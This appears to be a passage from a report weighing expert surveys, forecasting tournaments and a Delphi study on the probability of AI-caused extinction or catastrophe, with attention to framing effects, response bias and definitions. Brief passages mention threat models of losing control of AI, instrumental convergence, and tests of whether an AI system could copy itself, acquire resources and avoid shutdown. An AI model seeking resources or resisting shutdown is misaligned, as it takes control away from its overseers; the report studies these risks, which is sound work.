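In a 2023 survey, 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, but 48 per cent of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance.

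### Answers that do not fit together

Losing control of AI is one way advances in AI could end humanity, so the control version describes a narrower event than the general version and should receive a lower probability. Respondents gave it a higher one in both years. In 2023 its mean was 3.2 points higher, about 2.7 times the standard error of the difference, so chance is an unlikely explanation. This looks like the conjunction fallacy that Yudkowsky described. Some respondents may instead have read the question as conditional, asking how likely extinction is *if* people cannot control AI.

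Answers to the long-run question are also hard to reconcile with answers to the general version. If only high-level machine intelligence could destroy humanity, the risk given that such machines exist can't be lower than the overall risk. Yet respondents' average estimate was 9 per cent for the risk given such machines and 16.2 per cent for the overall risk. The format of the long-run question may explain this, because dividing 100 per cent among five outcomes makes respondents consider the good ones as well. Some respondents may also have had disasters from weaker AI in mind.

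Framing had a larger effect on dates. The 2023 respondents gave a 50 per cent chance of machines doing every *task* better than people by 2047, but gave the same chance of machines being able to do every *occupation* only by 2116. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Asking for the year in which the chance would reach 50 per cent also produced a date 17 years away, while asking for the chance by given years produced a date 34 years away.

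*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cites the 69-year gap between forecasts for tasks and occupations as evidence of strong framing effects. However, it mistakenly describes the question using Müller and Bostrom's easier standard, which requires AI to match a typical person in most professions. The mistake is easy to make because the two surveys use the same name for different standards.

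Grace and colleagues take these inconsistencies as evidence that even the average answer to a single question may not be accurate. They also note that averaging many noisy guesses sometimes gives a good estimate, so it is unclear how accurate this average is.

### The 2024 round

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The figures here are second-hand, from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), on a Hungarian business news site, and from the American commentator Hanania. According to Portfolio, the team wrote to 19,874 addresses from the same six venues and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10 per cent. They analysed 1,580 replies after removing people they had invited by mistake.

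On the general version, the median rose from 5 to 10 per cent and the mean from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. Across all three versions, the mean was 18.2 per cent, 51 per cent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent. Hanania reports quartiles of 1, 10 and 25 per cent, which are consistent with those shares, and concludes that the field cannot agree on anything.

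The doubling of the median probably reflects a small change in opinion. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump straight from 5 to 10 per cent. In 2023, about 47 per cent of respondents to the three versions already gave at least 10 per cent, so a rise of about four or five points in that share was enough to move the median to 10.

The drop in the response rate from 15 to 10 per cent makes the comparison less reliable. Portfolio also reports the survey team's warning that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which the team took names. And a survey from December 2024 cannot reflect how researchers' views may have changed after the advances of 2025 and 2026.

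### Who replies

About 85 per cent of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not take part. If those who did were unusually worried about AI, the published figures are too high. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports this and other criticisms from AI researchers. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation, as she generally ignores emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspects that such surveys attract junior people, who receive fewer emails, and people who are keen to be heard. She also objects that the six venues leave out the main conferences on AI and ethics.

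AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace wrote in 2025, responds in detail to the charge that participation was biased. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". The team sent at least four reminders and paid $50 for a questionnaire that took a median of 16 minutes, after a pilot in which payment substantially raised the response rate. In 2022 Grace had tried different logos and affiliations on the invitations, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group known for its alarm about AI. She saw no systematic effect on response rates, though this was not a careful experiment.

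Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on 369 people who replied and 589 who did not. The share of people working in industry was 61 per cent as large among those who replied as among those who did not, and the share of women was 66 per cent as large. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69 per cent as likely to reply as the average person contacted, so Mitchell was right that senior people take part less often. But seniority made little difference to the answers. Among all respondents, 57.8 per cent put the probability of extremely bad outcomes at 5 per cent or more, compared with 59 per cent of those with at least 1,000 citations and 56.3 per cent of those with at least 10,000. The group that differed most from the overall figure was people with 20 or more years in their field, at 48 per cent.

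The strongest evidence that activists did not produce the 5 per cent median for extinction or disempowerment is that respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median. Those who had thought about it a lot gave 9 per cent. An appendix table shows a much larger gap, with 71 per cent of those who had thought a lot putting the probability of extremely bad outcomes above 10 per cent, against 34 per cent of those who had thought little. These figures can't be right as printed, because the overall share was 38 per cent, which would leave almost nobody with a moderate interest in the subject giving that answer.

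In 2023, 95 per cent of respondents finished the survey, and at least 90 per cent of those who saw any given question answered it. Some questions received few replies because versions were randomly allocated among respondents, not because many people skipped them, as critics had assumed. The evidence against mass skipping is weaker for 2022, when only 73 per cent finished and 149 people answered the general version.

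A further 492 people opened the 2023 survey and left without answering anything. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions, and others may have left for similar reasons. AI Impacts points out that people could see only three pages before having to answer something, and that only the third mentioned extinction. If all 492 left because they thought the risk was below 5 per cent, adding them to the long-run question would reduce the share giving at least 5 per cent from 58 to 49 per cent, and the median would fall to just under 5 per cent.

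The views of people who never opened the survey are the larger unknown. For the median of everyone contacted to be at least 5 per cent, about 49 per cent of non-respondents would have to give an answer that high, compared with 58 per cent of those who replied. If the share among non-respondents were nine or ten points lower than among respondents, the median would fall below 5 per cent, though probably not far below. None of the checks could detect a gap of that size. In 2024 AI Impacts asked people who declined to take part to explain why. Only 12 did, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent the outcomes they expected from such research.

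### Whether the questions lead the respondent

Dietterich objected to the survey's content. He told Scientific American that many of the questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that some required respondents to assume high-level machine intelligence would exist, which not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, did take part and regretted it, because the survey's questions called for speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

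The assumption that Dietterich disliked does not seem to account for the results. It appears in the long-run question, which produced the lowest mean of the four, and not in the three extinction versions. Van Erven's complaint is harder to answer. The control version suggests a vague mechanism, and respondents gave it a higher probability than the version that suggests none. Describing a scenario can evidently raise the estimates, so a questionnaire with detailed scenarios might alarm readers more without being more accurate.

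Another objection is that people who say 5 per cent may mean something far smaller. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, members of the public who saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, gave estimates of AI extinction risk nearly a million times lower than those who didn't. AI Impacts replies that someone who believes the chance is one in a million would round it to 0 or 1 per cent, not 5. It also notes that respondents who had thought more about the subject gave somewhat higher numbers. The reply is reasonable for people who gave 5 or 10 per cent, but an experiment on AI researchers would be better evidence.

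Grace acknowledges that nobody knows how much of the 5 per cent refers to everyone dying, because the three extinction versions of the question also include "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". She suspects the fraction is low, since some respondents wrote in risks other than extinction and AI researchers often seem more worried about other things. The median is therefore an estimate for existential catastrophe, as this report uses the term, and a headline saying that researchers see a 5 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity goes beyond the data.

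Some critics also distrust the survey's funding. Its funders include Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and AI Impacts has taken money from other backers of effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a major threat to humanity. Grace answers that such funding is easy to find, so the team has little reason to please any particular funder, and that much of the money goes to respondents to reduce the bias that critics suspect. The team also registered its 2023 analysis in advance and published the anonymised data, which lets sceptics check the calculations, though not the choice of questions.

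Dietterich doubts that most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis, and nobody asks them to justify their numbers. Grace makes only modest claims about the accuracy of the numbers as forecasts. She argues that the survey shows some people working in AI are worried about extinction, which others had often denied.

### What researchers name without prompting

In a 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues with over 4,000 replies, however, only 3 per cent of researchers named existential risk when asked an open question about their main worry. AI Impacts considers that survey's methods weaker than its own. The response rate was 4 per cent, and the analysis apparently left out about a fifth of completed questionnaires.

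The two results are compatible. Someone can put a 5 per cent chance on existential catastrophe and still name disinformation as the main worry, because disinformation is already happening. The 2023 AI Impacts survey shows the same pattern. When respondents rated how much concern eleven possible problems deserved over the next thirty years, 86 per cent chose substantial or extreme concern for the spread of false information, the highest share for any of the eleven.

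A 2022 survey of researchers in computational linguistics, which Grace and colleagues cite, asked whether respondents agreed with a statement instead of asking for a probability. In it, 36 per cent agreed it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. "Plausible" could mean anything from a small chance to a large one, so this share cannot be turned into a probability.

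In a more recent but small poll, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026, about a month after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, in the French business publication Alliancy, says that more than four in ten put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century at 10 per cent or higher. If the 103 were a random sample, the sampling error would be about ten percentage points either way. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, on the Romanian technology site Playtech, reports that anyone who had contributed to a paper on AI or machine learning, peer-reviewed or not, could qualify.

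Even so, the poll's results follow the same pattern as those of the larger surveys. According to Playtech, 30.4 per cent found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 33.3 per cent found it somewhat plausible. Yet 48.5 per cent expected AI to have a good effect on humanity in the long run. Malicious use by people was the most common choice for the main danger over the next ten years, at 37.9 per cent.

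### Safety specialists and interested audiences

People who work on AI safety give much higher estimates. Bensinger (2021), in *Existential risk from AI survey results*, sent a survey to about 117 people working on long-term risk from AI, and 44 replied. It asked how likely each of two causes was to make the future drastically less valuable than it could have been. The median estimate was 20 per cent for humanity doing too little technical safety research and 30 per cent for AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended.

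Bensinger, who worked at MIRI and had openly said he thought the risk was high, acknowledged that this might have influenced the replies. A reader compared the results with the much lower median for AI in the 2008 Oxford poll. Part of the gap arises because the Oxford question covered only extinction before 2100.

Five years later, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leading figures in AI safety, asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* (2026) reports the answers of the 59 people who agreed to publication. The median was 25 per cent, the mean was 34 per cent, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 14 to 50 per cent. Commenters point out that researchers who think AI's ethical problems matter more than extinction are unlikely to attend a summit on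 existential security.

An audience with no professional connection to the subject can be even more pessimistic. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at a Harvard University event that adapted the general version of the question in the AI Impacts survey. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40 to 60 per cent range and the mean was 50.5 per cent.

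| Group | Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference authors, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| Conference authors, 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 10% | 18.3% |
| Safety specialists, 2021 | Future drastically less valuable, because AI did not do what was intended | 30% | – |
| Safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 25% | 34% |
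| Harvard audience, 2026 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 40–60% | 50.5% |

The Harvard figure is not directly comparable with the researchers' 5 per cent. The Harvard respondents were self-selected, since people who believe AI is dangerous are more likely to spend an evening hearing about it. The talks cannot have influenced the answers, because the survey took place beforehand. The report of the event lists several other differences. The Harvard version added a parenthesis about AI development continuing "unimpeded", respondents chose a band instead of writing a number, and more than two years of progress in AI separated the surveys.

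Selection alone can produce a figure as high as the safety leaders'. About one in ten respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey put the probability of extremely bad outcomes at 25 per cent or more. A summit attended only by those respondents would have had a median of at least 25 per cent without anyone changing their mind. Some selection is inevitable, because few people devote a career to preventing a disaster they consider very unlikely.

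The specialists may also know arguments that other researchers don't. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that many had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety. Only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. The experts who were least concerned about catastrophe were also the least familiar with such ideas. Still, 78 per cent of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

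Field's result fits two explanations. Learning the arguments may make people more worried, in which case the specialists' higher estimates deserve extra weight. Or worried people may be more likely to seek out the arguments, in which case familiarity with them is little reason to give those estimates extra weight. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations, but an experiment could, by teaching the arguments to a random half of a group of researchers and comparing the two halves' estimates some months later.

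### Personal statements in autumn 2026

Most of the estimates that reached the public in autumn 2026 came from individuals. After Hubinger's post in September, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, also discussed the chance of extinction within ten years on the BBC programme Newsnight. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), he said that a 10 per cent chance "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate" and that "Nobody knows how to estimate it".

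Paul Christiano, whose earlier figure of about 10 per cent is in Aird's database, gave no number in September. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Such a loss of control would be an existential catastrophe even if it killed no one, and his timeframe is vaguer than Hubinger's but evidently shorter. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, went furthest, telling Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that the most likely outcome was everyone on the planet dying, though he gave no date in the quoted remark.

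These statements cannot be averaged, because they concern different events over different periods. They are also not independent. Hinton seems to be judging a figure already in circulation, so his statement should not count as a second estimate of 10 per cent. Someone whose own estimate was 5 or 20 per cent could also have called 10 per cent "not unreasonable".

Hubinger's estimate shows that someone who works on making Anthropic's models safe, and who sees unpublished results, thinks extinction within a decade is a serious possibility. The public has only the figure, so readers can't check his reasoning, tell how much of his belief comes from the unpublished results and how much from arguments anyone can read, or know whether a colleague with the same information would have said 1 per cent.

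Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected in comments to Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. Hubinger's deadline makes the claim testable in principle, but the test is weak. If humanity is still here in September 2036, someone who was evenly split between a ten-year risk of 10 per cent and a risk of zero should lower the probability of the 10 per cent view only from 50 to 47 per cent. The same ten years of survival would test a forecast of 90 per cent much more severely, lowering its probability from 50 to about 9 per cent.

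## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

A typical respondent to the 2023 AI Impacts survey spent 16 minutes on it and did not have to justify any estimates. In forecasting tournaments and expert panels, the organisers choose the participants, ask for written reasons, and let participants read one another's arguments and revise their estimates. Some also pay for accurate forecasts. Written reasons can show that someone misread the question, and exchanging arguments can give participants facts they had missed.

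Forecasting tournaments have worked well on short-range questions, such as who would win a foreign election or how the price of gold would change. Philip Tetlock's research used questions like these to identify superforecasters. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and it is hard to find near-term events that stand in for the long-run outcome.

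### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. By Williams's count, the 169 forecasters were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or climate change. Everyone estimated the chance of global catastrophe and of human extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100, and answered a random selection of 45 shorter-range questions. Ezra Karger, an economist who helped to run the tournament, described its four stages to Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*:

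1. Each person gave forecasts in private.
2. Superforecasters worked in teams with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts, and revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged the teams, so that experts and superforecasters had to argue with each other, and everyone could revise again.
4. Each team read the forecasts of other teams and made its last changes.

The participants wrote more than five million words of explanation along the way.

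The organisers spent about six months on definitions, and settled on the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years for a catastrophe and fewer than 5,000 people left alive for extinction. Neither covers a future in which most people survive but permanently lose control. A person's estimate for existential catastrophe is therefore at least as high as their extinction estimate, but it could be above or below their catastrophe estimate.

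These are the median forecasts for disasters caused by AI. The experts in the table are the AI specialists only.

| Outcome caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10% die, by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Over 10% die, by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Over 10% die, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction, by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' probability of extinction from AI is about eight times the superforecasters', and their probability of an AI catastrophe is nearly six times as high. The experts did not give higher figures for every risk, since both groups put the probability of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids at about 0.004 per cent. Forecasters can consult a long record of natural events, but they have no such record for the AI risks on which the two groups disagreed.

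Both groups thought most AI catastrophes would leave survivors. The experts' median probability for extinction is a quarter of their median for catastrophe, and the superforecasters' is less than a fifth of theirs. In the 2008 Oxford poll, by contrast, the median was the same for a billion deaths as for extinction. Several teams argued that an AI system would have little reason to hunt down people in remote places. One pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara, and that uncontacted tribes alone number about ten thousand, twice the number of survivors allowed under the tournament's definition of extinction.

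The two groups were closer on how AI would develop. The experts expected an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, by 2046, and the superforecasters expected one by 2060. They differed far more on what would follow. The experts gave a 25 per cent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 per cent in some year before 2100, and the superforecasters gave 2 or 3 per cent. In their written arguments, people with low estimates tended to expect that regulation or caution would keep dangerous systems out of use, and that researchers would align AI with human values.

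A survey after the tournament asked some of the participants to suppose that AI able to replace human labour cheaply arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 then rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and the experts' rose from 2 to 6 per cent. Someone who held both of the superforecasters' median estimates could give such AI at most a 22.5 per cent chance of arriving by 2070, because a higher chance would put the total risk above 0.225 per cent. That is hard to reconcile with a median date of 2060 for an advanced system. However, the two definitions of AI differ, and medians of different questions need not be consistent in the way one person's answers would be.

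### Paying for forecasts that nobody can check

To reward accuracy on the short-range questions, the organisers set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030. They used a proper scoring rule, a formula under which people do best, on average, by reporting what they believe. One common rule fines a forecaster the square of the distance between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who believes the chance is 10 per cent, and says so, expects a fine of

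0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09.

Under the Brier scoring rule, a forecaster who believes an event has a 10 per cent chance expects a penalty of 0.09 for reporting 10 per cent and 0.10 for reporting 0 or 20 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the first short-range questions have since resolved.

No such bonus can work for extinction by 2100. For the long-range questions, participants gave their own estimates without reward, then earned money for predicting what the superforecasters and the experts would say. This technique, called reciprocal scoring, did well in an earlier experiment, in which Karger and his collaborators divided 1,500 members of the public into three groups to answer short-range questions. The first group received no reward for accuracy, the second received one for being close to the truth, and the third for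 being close to a panel of superforecasters. The second and third groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the first.

In the tournament, the participants who best predicted other people's answers also gave lower probabilities for every risk. If skill at this task carries over to forecasting the distant future, the lower probabilities should get more weight. However, the superforecasters' advantage came mostly from predicting the answers of other superforecasters. They form a small community and talk to one another a great deal, so they may simply have known their colleagues' views.

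Paying people also does not help with the trouble they have with very small numbers. Alongside the tournament, the organisers ran an experiment that gave members of the public a list of rare events, such as death by lightning, with their probabilities. With the list, the public's median estimate for AI extinction by 2100 fell from 2 per cent, which was between the estimates of the tournament's two groups, to one in 30 million. When the organisers later removed the rarest events from such a list, several people picked the lowest number that remained. They may have meant "very unlikely" all along, with no particular figure in mind.

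When Karger gave the interview in 2024, nobody had repeated this test on experts or superforecasters. A Forecasting Research Institute staff member, commenting on the Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, expected a smaller effect on these groups, because the experts had mostly settled their views beforehand and superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities. A reader replied that the public's estimates had shifted by six orders of magnitude, so even a much smaller effect could change the results enormously.

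### What four months of argument changed

Between the first stage and the last, the AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 fell from 6 to 3 per cent and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5 to 0.38 per cent. The gap narrowed from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, but the ratio between the medians fell only from 12 to about 8. The superforecasters moved away from the experts' view, and Karger did not attribute the experts' change to persuasion, because growing public attention to AI safety may have reassured them.

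Some exchanges were unproductive. Karger recalls an expert basing a forecast on Toby Ord's figures in *The Precipice* and a superforecaster replying that these were one philosopher's opinion, not evidence. Other people changed their minds when someone pointed out a fact they had overlooked, but this happened too rarely to bring the groups into agreement.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say the deadlock would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence impartially. They think it more likely that people looked for support for what they already believed, especially on distant questions, where they would never be proved wrong. As evidence, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated how worried others were. In the interview,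 Karger gave another possible explanation for the first finding, which is that a trend about to take off looks, in its early years, much like one that will stay flat. The worried group's short-range forecasts could therefore have looked ordinary even if the group was right about the long run.

Participants also complained that the format made them spread their effort over dozens of questions, argue in comment threads with a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and wait a week or more for replies. One commenter reported that 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. If the first and last medians cover different people, dropouts may explain part of the change between them.

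Neither group was a random sample. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, who tend to worry about AI, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. The superforecasters may also have been more worried than their peers, since three declined Karger's invitation because they thought the risks were negligible and preferred to do something else. We therefore can't infer the views of AI researchers or good forecasters in general from the disagreement between these two carefully chosen groups.

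### The adversarial collaboration

The Institute followed up with a smaller project on AI. In April and May 2023 it brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed, and it published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were experts recommended by effective altruists, including staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

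Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute defined this as extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A world under permanent AI control with a large population and a working economy would not count. The concerned group's median fell from 25 per cent at the start to 20 per cent at the end, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

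Poor communication does not seem to explain the gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well, both during the project and in later surveys. The participants then searched for cruxes, meaning questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds about 2100. For a concerned person whose estimate is 25 per cent, a useful crux might be an event with a 20 per cent chance of happening that would lower the estimate to 6.2 per cent if it happened and raise it to 29.7 per cent if it did not. Weighted by their chances, the two new estimates must average 25 per cent, because anyone who expected to end up lower should lower their estimate now.

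The question expected to do most to narrow the gap between the two groups' estimates of catastrophe was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics gave this about a 1 per cent chance, and said such a finding would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1 to about 1 per cent. Without such a finding, the concerned group would worry less. For the median pair of participants, learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5 per cent.

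Other cruxes mattered mainly to one side. The concerned group cared most about progress in alignment research, but also about whether a war between major powers would start by 2030. The sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. AI's effect on the economy in the next few years, though often debated, mattered little to either side. Both groups cared a lot about whether people they respected would change their minds.

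The two groups disagreed partly about timing. The sceptics gave a 90 per cent chance, and the concerned group 88 per cent, that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant areas by 2100. But when the Institute asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

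The groups' estimates were also much closer for the chance of extinction, the loss of half the population or very low human well-being within the next thousand years. The sceptics gave 30 per cent and the concerned group 40 per cent. Spread evenly over the period, the sceptics' 30 per cent would amount to about 2.3 per cent by 2100. Their estimate for the narrower event by that date was 0.12 per cent, so they must expect milder harms, later harms or both.

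The project could not explain why the sceptics expect more than three centuries to pass between AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental work and AI that runs the world, and the Institute lists the question as open. Some sceptics argued that physical abilities would lag behind, or that a long tail of tasks would still need people. The Institute also traces part of the dispute to general outlook. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group began from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Settling any single question about AI by 2030 would do little to change these starting points.

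Participants who disagreed about the probability sometimes agreed about what to do. Several sceptics called their own estimates worryingly high, and one said that a 1 per cent chance of 60 per cent of humanity dying should prompt the same policy response as a 25 per cent chance.

### Forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress

Since June 2025 the Institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys several hundred experts, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, so the organisers can follow how their views change. The experts include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people at AI companies, and they also give written reasons for their answers. The ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and asked about catastrophe under two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant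 to human workers, while in the rapid scenario it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

The table gives the median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe, defined as in the tournament.

| Scenario | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The tournament's AI experts gave 12 per cent by 2100 without assuming how fast AI would progress, which is higher than the panel's median even for rapid progress. The panel gave its lower figure after four more years of advances in AI, which might have been expected to raise it. The most likely explanation is that the panel recruited a broader range of experts.

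Conditioning on a scenario separates disagreement about how fast AI will develop from disagreement about how dangerous it will be. Suppose two people both accept the panel's medians for 2100, and treat every future without rapid progress as a slow one. The first gives rapid progress a 20 per cent chance and the second 80 per cent. Their overall estimates are

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2% = 8.4%.

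If a survey asked only for the overall figure, one forecaster's answer would be more than twice the other's, even though they agree on the danger at any given speed of AI progress. As 2030 approaches and it becomes clearer which scenario is more accurate, both can update their figures without a new survey.

The difference between the scenarios may not be due to speed alone, because worlds with rapid progress may also differ in other ways, such as having weaker regulation or fiercer competition between companies. The Forecasting Research Institute claims only that the method partly identifies the additional risk. Optimists and pessimists agreed in their written reasons that faster progress leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and prompt governments to act before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

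The panel also estimated the chance of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause. With rapid progress, the median expert gave 15 per cent by 2100. The Institute divided each person's figure for AI by the same person's figure for all causes, and the median share was 67 per cent with rapid progress and about 30 per cent with slow progress. With slow progress, a 2 per cent AI risk that makes up 30 per cent of the total implies a total of nearly 7 per cent. The risk from other causes is therefore about 5 percentage points in both scenarios, and rapid progress increases the risk from AI. This estimate is approximate because it combines medians that may belong to different people. Some experts also doubted that the risk from AI can be separated from the rest, arguing that AI is becoming involved in every other route to catastrophe.

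The same experts thought a smaller disaster, causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, was far more likely, and gave it a 62 per cent chance by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70 per cent and the public 35 per cent. The superforecasters had been much less worried than the experts about extinction in 2022, but were slightly more worried about smaller disasters in 2026. Forecasters most often expected such a disaster to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. If one does happen, the experts thought there was a 25 per cent chance it would be by 2031 and a 50 per cent chance it would be by 2035.

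### The Delphi study of 2026

In the Delphi method, participants answer anonymously and revise their answers over several rounds. This is meant to keep the benefits of discussion without the pressure of a meeting. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous name or a confident speaker to sway the group, and the repeated rounds help remove accidental disagreement, such as when two people read the same definition differently.

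Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, applied the method to 24 kinds of AI risk with 272 experts from 37 countries. In September 2025, the experts rated the risks and gave their reasons. In October, they saw charts of the group's answers along with the anonymous reasons, and could revise their own answers. In November, they did the same with the October results. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

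For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Harm counted as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. They did this once assuming business as usual, with no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming that governments and companies make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

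Under business as usual, the experts' average probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. These are the five with the highest average severity. The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals, which show sampling error, not how far the experts disagreed.

| Risk | Catastrophic harm by 2030 | Sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
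| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The count of 18 is uncertain, since the interval for false information extends below 10 per cent. Saeri and colleagues describe the 10 per cent line as a reference point and acknowledge that small changes to the severity scale could move some risks across it. With practical efforts to reduce the risks, all 24 stayed at 5 per cent or more, and five stayed above 10 per cent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation.

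These probabilities cannot be added up. If 18 risks each had a 10 per cent chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85 per cent. If the risks tended to happen together, the chance could be little more than the largest single estimate, about 21.5 per cent. Saeri and colleagues expect the risks to be correlated, but did not ask for the combined probability. The categories also overlap, because an AI system that helps make a biological weapon could belong under either of the first two.

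### How much the thresholds explain

The Delphi study's highest estimate, a 21.5 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2030, is over 20 times the expert panel's estimate for that year under rapid progress (1 per cent) and about 270 times its estimate under slow progress (0.08 per cent). Most of this gap comes from different definitions of catastrophe. The panel's threshold for deaths is a tenth of humanity, or about 830 million people, which is 830 times the Delphi threshold of one million. In the Delphi study, a loss of $100 billion also counts as a catastrophe, even if nobody dies.

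That sum is also the financial threshold for the panel's smaller harm event, which allows a fairer comparison. The panel gave that event a 62 per cent chance by 2050, and a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031 if it happens at all, which implies roughly 16 per cent by 2031. Changing the definition therefore raises the panel's estimate from 1 per cent or less to about 16 per cent, close to the Delphi results. Current losses are not far from this size. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion of losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, and the panel's median forecast for 2031 with rapid AI progress was $70 billion. Saeri and colleagues originally set their threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot because some AI risks already cost more than that every year.

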